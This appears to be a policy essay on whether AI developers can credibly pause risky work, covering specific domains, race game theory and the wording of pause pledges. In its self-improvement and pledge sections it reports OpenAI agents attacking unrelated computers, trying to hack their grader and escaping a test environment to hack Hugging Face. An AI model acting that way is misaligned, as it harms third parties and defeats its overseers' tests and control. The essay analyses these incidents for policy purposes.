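Amodei argues that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. But if some of what Anthropic means by mass surveillance is lawful, a clause allowing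 any lawful use would permit it.

The sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson complained that the department paired its compromise wording with legal language that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

Keeping the pledge put a $200 million contract at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Defense Department then ordered Claude's removal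 within 180 days.

A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued in November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This is awkward for such pledges because a customer may drop a supplier for having the technical control it would need to enforce a limit.

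The case for holding back is strongest for weapons, because the dead cannot be compensated and people near a target cannot opt out. But the US government is elected and entitled to make military decisions, as Amodei accepts, so a company that refuses a lawful use is substituting its own judgement for that of officials whom voters can remove. Still, a refusal to sell does not stop the government from acting, and Anthropic promised to help the department move to another provider. Refusing is therefore closer to a contractor declining a job than to a veto, and for the same reason it can only do so much to protect anyone.

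Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the limits held. Scientific American asked whether Anthropic could maintain its restrictions once its models were running inside classified military networks. The public cannot check that, and the company may not be able to either.

### Companion chatbots for minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character over weeks or months. Character.AI, one of the largest providers, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited them to two hours a day until then, and they could still make videos and stories afterwards. Several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with one of its characters. Minors were less than a tenth of its users, so the company gave up less than it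 might seem. Meta announced a similar pause in January 2026, stopping teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.

Children are not well placed to judge the risk here, and a product that encourages attachment is harder to stop using. Both facts weaken the usual argument against a pause, which is that the user bears most of the harm and can stop at any time. Most harms, such as lost sleep or neglected friendships, are reversible, but suicide is not.

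There is less evidence of harm than the lawsuits suggest. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek an AI friend, and the survey cannot show which came first. About 93% of the whole group had at least one strong in-person friendship. A pause could help settle the question if researchers followed the teenagers who lost access. It might also send them to general-purpose chatbots, which can serve as companions with less supervision.

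A company can carry out this pause without changing the rest of its research, and a journalist can test it by opening an account with a false age. The weak point is age checking, which fails to block some children and requires adults to prove who they are.

### Copied voices and likenesses

Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording and put their face into a video. Some developers restrict its use. OpenAI announced a voice-copying tool called Voice Engine in March 2024 but withheld it from general release, citing the risk of impersonation. Microsoft limits its custom voice and avatar services to customers who register a particular use. In October 2025, OpenAI also paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app, Sora, at the request of King's estate.

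Voice cloning is the one kind of AI work where getting each person's consent is often practical. A company can ask permission before copying someone's voice, which protects that person while allowing useful work such as restoring speech to people who have lost it. Pausing the whole technology would also block copying that people have agreed to, so a rule requiring permission is usually better.

Requiring a speaker's permission to copy their voice does not protect the people who hear a fake. A parent who sends money after a call in a child's copied voice had no chance to refuse, and may not get the money back. The best argument for a temporary halt is that it would give banks and telephone companies time to replace checks that rely on a voice. But voice-copying tools are already free to download, so a halt by a few companies would provide little of that time, and outsiders could see only that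 those companies had stopped.

### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Halting work on AI that builds AI would address a much larger danger. Amodei writes that unchecked self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that companies should pursue self-improvement very carefully, if at all. There are several reasons to treat it differently from other capabilities.

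The most obvious reason to consider pausing work on AI that helps build other AI is speed. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic comes from an early stage, when people still direct most of the work. If each model shortens the time needed to build the next, developers will also have less time to test each one, while legislatures will still take just as long to pass laws.

A model that helps choose the training data or write the code for its successor could also pass on a flaw that nobody has noticed, and people are less likely to notice it as they review less of the work. Amodei's second reason for slowing down concerns a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including in ways that sacrificed individual agents for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but agents that behaved this way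 while training a new model could do much more harm.

Self-improvement also happens inside the company, before any customer or release inspector sees the result. It can advance many hazardous skills at once, because a system that is much better at AI research can be used to make systems that are better at hacking, biology and persuasion. A limit on one of those skills does not restrict the others.

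Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that restraint may be necessary because making AI safe takes time. If there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, then anyone who rules out slowing down has accepted extinction in those scenarios. Carlsmith concludes that people should at least build the ability to stop, even if they are not sure they will need it. This is a good argument for preparing a pause, but it does not establish when to begin one, which depends on how likely those scenarios are and what people would do with the time.

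Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying.

The strongest practical objection to pausing AI research done by AI is that this work is hard to separate from other AI work. A tool that writes code for a bank can also write code for training a model. AI is also doing safety research, which Carlsmith regards as essential because human researchers are too few and too slow. A complete ban on AI doing AI research would stop that safety research. An exemption for safety would be easy to abuse, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful researcher.

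Restraint can also backfire. Carlsmith's main worries are that enforcing it internationally would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that it could help authoritarian governments gain ground. Another worry is that improvements could build up unused during a pause and then arrive faster than society can adapt. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, and compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison works if both sides slow down, though experiments are harder to count than missiles were, and a company or country that slows alone could fall further behind with each generation of models.

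Frontier development depends on very large numbers of specialised chips from a narrow supply chain, which Carlsmith sees as a source of leverage. That leverage helps more with the largest training runs than with research on smaller ones.

Superintelligence raises a further difficulty because it is an outcome of AI work, and a company cannot stop at the threshold if nobody knows where it is until a model has crossed it. A workable pause therefore has to apply to an earlier activity, such as using the newest model to improve the next. Anthropic's 14-day wait does this, though only briefly. The wait is definite enough to check, since an embedded evaluator could look up when a model finished training and when researchers first used it.

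### Biological design

Some AI systems design proteins or predict how a change to a genome will affect an organism. The same capabilities could help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Everyone would be exposed to an outbreak, and an infectious agent cannot be recalled, so the potential harm is close in severity to that from superintelligence.

Developers of AI for biology can pause one part of their work without stopping the rest. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute in 2025, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Most biologists lose little from this exclusion. However, it is not secure, because the model is public and other researchers have found that further training can restore some of the missing ability.

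In 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI pledged to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The pledge covers the step at which a design is physically made, but doesn't restrict the software. Suppliers can keep records of orders, whereas outsiders could hardly tell whether a laboratory had stopped its computer work.

There is a stronger case for holding back particular AI biology data and models until screening is reliable than for pausing the whole field. A full pause would be hard to defend because it would delay medicines and vaccines, including vaccines against the outbreaks it was meant to prevent. Biologists have similarly proposed not creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, while continuing the rest of synthetic biology.

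### Hacking and codebreaking

Skill at finding software flaws helps both attackers who exploit them and engineers who repair them. Delaying a model's release can therefore favour defenders, provided they get the model first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

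On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected defenders had a head start of about two months. That is useful to a company that can repair its software in days, but much less useful to a hospital running old equipment, which was also unlikely to be selected.

The Chinese company Moonshot acted at an earlier stage. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Giving up some performance was a greater sacrifice than making a promise. But the model kept most of its hacking ability, presumably because hacking draws on general programming skill. In November,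 Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with the necessary computers can now train it further, and Moonshot cannot take it back.

Codebreaking is a purer case of withholding knowledge. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The pause applies to publication, and they did not say they would stop the research. It is meant to give others time to move to newer standards, which both companies now plan to do themselves by the middle of 2027.

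Developers have a strong reason to wait before publishing weaknesses in encryption, because most people cannot choose the encryption that protects their bank or medical records, and nobody can make those records private again after someone has read them. But two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third could as well, and secrecy leaves the public unable to judge how urgent the problem is. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. This outside confirmation makes the announcement more believable, though it cannot show that the methods have stayed secret.

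### Systems that might be conscious

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He was concerned about the AI systems themselves, whereas in every other domain the victims are people. If a system could suffer, a company could copy it millions of times before anyone recognised its suffering. The system would have had no say in its creation and might have no way to refuse its work.

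This argument does not require much confidence that machines can be conscious, because even a small chance of suffering on a very large scale may justify caution if the sacrifices involved are modest. But "knowingly risks" is hard to apply, since scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Some would say that every large model carries the risk and others that none does, so Metzinger's moratorium could stop most of frontier AI or almost nothing, depending on which view is applied.

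Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas gave a different answer in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They would allow research on AI consciousness, giving priority to work that helps people recognise conscious systems and prevent their mistreatment. They argue that developers should create systems that might be conscious only where this contributes significantly to those goals, and with safeguards against suffering. A moratorium could halt careful research while companies kept building more complex systems for other reasons. Their approach avoids this problem, but it relies on researchers to judge whether their own experiments are worth the risk.

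Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that *seems* conscious, because users will become attached to it and campaign for its rights. Outsiders could check whether a company kept to this limit by talking to the system. But the limit would not protect a system that suffered without showing it, and could make such a system harder to recognise.

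### The domains compared

No domain gets a clear yes on every question. Use limits are easier to start because a company can adopt one immediately, but other sellers often serve the customers it turns away. Recursive self-improvement has the strongest case on harm but one of the weakest on separability, so a credible pause there would need a narrower target than "AI research" and someone inside the company to check it. Biological design and hacking fall in between, and the best opportunities there are limits on particular data, methods and releases. The entries in the table are judgements about typical cases.

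| Domain | Who bears the harm | Can they opt out? | Is the harm reversible? | Is the work separable? | Could outsiders see a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | People wrongly matched; anyone under watch | No | Partly | Yes, by customer and use | Partly, through public contracts |
| Weapons and mass surveillance | People near targets; people under watch | No | Deaths no; surveillance partly | Yes by contract, though definitions vary | Poorly in classified work |
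| Companion chatbots for minors | Young users and their families | Partly; children judge risk poorly | Usually; deaths no | Yes, with age checks | Yes, with test accounts |
| Copied voices and likenesses | The person copied; people deceived | The person copied sometimes; the deceived no | Partly | Mostly, by requiring permission | For a company's product yes; for downloaded tools no |
| Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence | Potentially everyone | No | Possibly not | Poorly, except for specific steps | Not without inside access |
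| Biological design | Potentially everyone | No | No, once an agent spreads | Partly, by data and DNA orders | DNA orders partly; computer work poorly |
| Hacking and codebreaking | Anyone who relies on the affected systems | Hardly | Software partly; exposed secrets no | Poorly for skills; better for release and methods | Release yes; research no |
| Systems that might be conscious | Possibly the systems themselves | No | Unknown | Poorly, without an agreed theory | No, without an agreed test |

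## Why a promise to hold back is hard to keep

Even if a company sincerely pledges to stop an activity that it is able to stop and that outsiders can watch, it may have good reason to break the pledge a year later.

### The commitment problem

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, and both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe the promise, but once free the victim will have no reason to keep it. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that going to the police would be dangerous for the victim too.

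Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a promise to hold back can be hard to keep even when nobody has bad intentions. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe it, they stay away and the government needs no dams. But if people build anyway, the government's best policy is to protect them, and anyone who foresees this will build. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent* because it is the best plan to announce but not the best one to carry out when the time comes.

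A pledge to pause tends to take effect when pausing would hurt the company most. Suppose a company promises in January to stop training if a model shows a dangerous ability. The promise brings goodwill and recruits, and perhaps milder regulation, and the company gives up nothing right away. If a model shows the ability in November, the company has already had most of those benefits, and stopping would now mean losing customers to a rival. The ability that triggers the pause, such as skill at AI research, may also be what makes the model valuable.

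### A game between two companies

Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace their work or race. The numbers stand for whatever the companies care about, such as profit, influence and their own safety.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing in either case. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising beforehand to pace does not help, because the promise does not change the payoffs.

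Restraint becomes possible if the companies face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each company paces until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Whether the companies keep to this rule depends on two quantities. The first is the *discount factor*, d, which is how much a company values next period's payoff compared with this period's. It is lower if the company is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end. The second, q, is the chance that cheating in one period is detected before the next.

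Call the lone racer's payoff T (5), the payoff when both pace R (3), and the payoff when both race P (1). Cheating for one period gains T − R immediately. With probability q the rival notices, and the cheat then loses R − P in every later period. A loss of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), today. Restraint lasts if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

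q · d/(1 − d) · (R − P) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form:

d · q · (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

With these payoffs, R − P and T − R are both 2, so they cancel, leaving q ≥ (1 − d)/d. If d is 0.8, q must be at least 0.25. At q = 0.25, pacing for ever is worth 3/0.2, or 15. Cheating once is worth 5 now plus 0.8 × (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 15), or 10, which also totals 15, so the company gains nothing by cheating. The condition is the same for a company that plans to cheat in every period until its rival notices.

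A patient company can therefore keep its word even if it would probably get away with cheating once. At d = 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At d = 0.5, detection must be certain, and if d is lower, even certain detection is not enough.

The model makes several assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- **No false alarms.** A company might leap ahead through a clever idea while keeping its pledge. If its rival mistakes this for cheating, restraint ends for good.
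- **Delayed results.** A company that paces while its rival races gets 0 instead of 3, and would know at once that something was wrong. Detection can be uncertain only if payoffs take time to appear, as market positions do.
- **A believable punishment.** After one company cheats, both would do better to forgive and return to pacing than to race for ever. A company that expects forgiveness has less to fear, so the threat has a commitment problem of its own.
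- **No known last period.** If both companies know when the contest will end, each will cheat in the last period. They then have nothing to protect in the period before it, and restraint unravels back to the start.
- **Two players.** Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China. Punishing one cheat by racing would also hurt every company that had kept its word.

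The payoffs also include only what the companies receive. A price-fixing cartel has the same structure, so a stable agreement is not necessarily good for the public. The public may also badly need restraint that the companies have too little incentive to maintain.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. A taste for risk alone could not explain their unsafe choices. Participants tended to stick with their early choices, and they also responded to what their opponent did and to the fear of falling behind. Company boards may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the result suggests that suspicion, as well as greed, can start a race.

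### When one winner takes everything

The repeated game sustains restraint because a company that cheats loses later payoffs, which may not be true in a race to build the first superintelligence. With d at 0.8 and detection certain, the condition fails if the lone racer's payoff exceeds 11. A company that expected a few months' lead to give it lasting dominance might value that lead at far more than 11. If winning also ends the contest, there is no later round in which anyone could punish the winner.

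*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind. Teams must complete a series of development steps, and those that follow safety procedures pay an extra cost and move more slowly. In a race of 12 steps, a careless team that moves one and a half times as fast as its careful rival finishes after 8 rounds, when the rival still has 4 steps to go. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which uses the same game, two safe teams finish together and split the prize. The 2019 model assumes that an accident hurts only the team that cut corners. If outsiders bore most of the harm, teams would be more tempted to cut corners than the model implies.

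*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety takes effort away from speed, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Teams also differ in *enmity*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains as how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 considers the two equally bad, while a team with an enmity of 0 is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win safely itself.

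Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by L and chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − L, so its chance of winning safely would be just under s − L. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − e) × s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore better for it if s is greater than L/e, which makes L/e the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity doubles the level to 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

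Extra teams also increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to catch up. More information helps in the repeated game, but it is a different kind of information. For restraint to work, companies need to know whether a rival is keeping its pledge, which an inspector could report without revealing how good the rival's unreleased models are.

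In both models, a company would rather race alone than pace together. Carlsmith argues that this may be wrong for superintelligence, because the winner could die too. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, you should rush too. But if the competitor is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the prize may not be worth it. In the two-company game, this is like cutting the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does.

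Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Mutual restraint then needs no punishment to enforce it, but each side must be confident that the other will hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the contest between countries, and argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

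The game the companies are playing depends partly on what their leaders believe about the danger. Carlsmith concedes that someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless of what others do. Evidence that convinces both sides the danger is real could therefore encourage restraint more than a larger penalty would.

### Signals that cost something

Outsiders cannot see whether a company is sincere, so they look for a *costly signal*, an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants who use education to show their ability. Let B be what a company gains when people believe it. The signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones if it costs the sincere company no more than B and the insincere one more than B:

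cost if sincere ≤ B < cost if insincere

Suppose a company gains 4 units of benefit if its promise is believed. By admitting embedded evaluators, a company that keeps its pledges might lose 1 unit through inconvenience and reduced secrecy, while a company that breaks them might lose 6 because the evaluators would report it. Only the company that keeps its pledges would then admit evaluators. If a six-week delay would lose either company 3 units, it doesn't show which kind of company is delaying, since both would accept that loss to gain 4. However large the loss, a delay is informative only to the extent that it hurts a company planning to race more than one planning to wait.

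On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers backed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

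In the words Berkowitz quotes, none of the three who replied promised any specific action. Critics can later quote a leader's public agreement, but that drawback is small and about the same for a sincere leader as for a cynical one. Altman also said, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That is a larger sacrifice, although a company might postpone a share sale for other reasons.

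A company's position in the race affects how credible its support for a slowdown is. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning and preparing its own share sale. A leader may benefit from a slowdown that holds everyone in place, so its support is weaker evidence of sincerity. Support from a company that is behind is not clearly better evidence, because that company might hope to catch up while the leader waits.

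In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes events force its decision. Past sacrifices are better evidence than words, but they do not show what the company would do if it had to give up more.

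On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a harsher test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in the companies' favour. Critics had made a similar point about the employee statement in July. One of their complaints, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

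Sacks cannot infer bad faith from a company's refusal of his dare, although acceptance would be informative. In the two-company game, a sincere company that expects its rival to race will race too, because it gets 1 instead of 0, and an insincere company does the same. The dare is fairer when applied to steps that a company can take alone without falling far behind, such as admitting evaluators. A company that endorses pacing but refuses inspection gives outsiders good reason to doubt its sincerity. Anthropic had committed to evaluators in that day's essay, and its delay in November partly met the rest of the dare.

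### Pledges that depend on others

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier developers, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language.

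The employees who signed did not promise to slow down, and they could not have bound their employers anyway. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories. He said they wanted to be able to pause later with a third party's support, not to pause now.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it. It can be enough to move every company from racing to pacing if they are in a stag hunt, but it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each company would still rather race.

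Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. One option is a *conditional pledge*, a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it. In the two-company game, if A signs and B does not, the pledge never takes effect and each gets 1, as before. If both sign and keep their word, each gets 3. Signing therefore removes the risk of being the only one holding back and getting 0. Treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

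With a conditional pledge, no company has to slow down first, but each is still tempted to cheat once everyone has joined. A company that races while the others hold back still gets a payoff of 5, so deterring it requires the same chance of detection as before. An insincere company also risks little by signing if it expects another to refuse, because the pledge would then not bind it.

If the condition for a pledge to take effect is too weak, companies that stay outside can overtake those that join, but if it is too strong, the pledge may never start. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said of the July statement that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". He may be right, but a company that waits for every country to join is not committed to slowing down in the meantime.

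Amodei's September plan combines the two approaches. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever others did, but left common limits on the rate of progress to be coordinated first among companies in democracies and then among governments. This order is sensible because it starts with the step that is easiest to take alone and makes later promises easier to check. But slowing down, the hardest part of the plan, still depended on others.

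### The length of the lead over China

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, they would still face competition from China. Amodei argues in the September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. His rule resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice* when enmity is highest, where the leader can take only as much precaution as its lead allows.

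Estimates of the lead vary widely:

- Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from spring 2026, put it at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, put the lead in research and development at a few months in October.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Among the causes were export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers.
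- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gave a performance gap of about 3%, which does not convert into months.

If the lead is two to nine months, Amodei's rule allows a slowdown shorter than the extra year or two he wants for alignment work. Slowing down for a year or two would require a longer lead or Chinese cooperation.

Opponents think the United States should not give up any of its lead over China to slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had attacked the idea in a series of posts that week. The argument against slowing down is strongest when one company stops alone, since its customers and researchers can move to less careful rivals. A lead over China does not protect such a company, because its nearest competitors are American. Asia Society cites 2025 data from the coding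 tool Cursor in which the most popular model changed nearly every month.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways such a company might slow down. A company that is *burning a lead* slows down only as much as it can without falling behind, while one that is *dropping out of the race* accepts falling behind. The objection has little force against burning a lead, but the benefit is limited because the company gains only as much time as its lead. A company that drops out can still do safety research for everyone and slightly reduce the pressure on others, but it cannot remove the danger posed by the companies that continue.

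Critics of the China argument question whether America's lead is fixed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from American work, through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. *America First* makes a similar suggestion about open models outside the United States, which it describes as speculative. It also suggests that American companies could protect their lead by delaying releases while still improving their models internally. Delaying releases in this way would not reduce the risk from recursive self-improvement.

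Parrack argues that the more important American advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has around 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead, match China's research speed with a fraction of its computers, and use others for safety and security. Parrack adds that racing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

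Anthropic also attributes the democracies' lead to computing power. This is a better answer to the China argument than the count of months, but it depends on export controls continuing to work. It also depends on American companies slowing down together, because a company that slows down alone does not have nine times the computing power of its American rivals.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Asia Society also doubts that the winner would take everything, because leading models are quickly becoming interchangeable. The repeated game is a fair model if that continues, because developers can then tolerate falling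 a few months behind, but not if recursive self-improvement makes a lead of a few months impossible to overcome. The record so far cannot settle which will happen, since no company has yet fully automated its research.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Racing would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

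It is uncertain whether China would slow down too. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having the same change of heart as the American executives. Two days later, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap but that both countries had expressed concern about the risks. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will refuse can be self-fulfilling. In September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could give each government some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger, although it would not slow either country down.

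## What the text of a pledge must settle

Rivals can punish a company for breaking a pledge only if they can tell that it did. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and nobody outside the company could show that it was not. A promise like that is almost impossible to break, so watching the company keep it reveals very little.

### Seven clauses

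Besides its trigger and exit condition, a pledge to pause must specify which activity it covers, what measure it uses, how long the pause lasts, who decides, and how the company may change the text. The example wordings below are for a company worried about AI that does AI research.

| Clause | Vague wording | Precise wording | What the vague wording allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | "We will pause frontier development." | "We will start no training run that uses more computing power than our last released model did." | Calling the next large run an update to an existing model |
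| Trigger | "If a model becomes dangerous" | "If a model completes half the tasks in a named test of AI research" | Finding the results worrying but not dangerous |
| Measure | "According to our evaluations" | "An outside evaluator runs the test, with the tools and computing budget our own researchers use." | Testing the model without its tools, so that it scores below the trigger |
| Length | "For as long as necessary" | "For at least 90 days, and then until we meet the exit condition" | Resuming after a week |
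| Exit condition | "When adequate safeguards are in place" | "When our monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts in a test their designers have not seen" | Adding any new safeguard and calling it adequate |
| Who decides | "We will determine when to resume." | "The evaluator must agree in writing, and our executives cannot overrule it." | Leaving the decision to the people responsible for the next launch |
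| Amendment | "We may update this policy as we learn more." | "A change that weakens this pledge takes effect after 180 days and never during a pause." | Deleting the pledge in the week a model triggers it |

The activity clause is hard to write because companies can relabel their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that would slow AI progress even if companies did this, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would pass both tests, but they wanted a narrower definition so that companies could use their remaining computers for safety research and outsiders could keep using the models. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities research, because restricting a harmless project does less damage than leaving a loophole.

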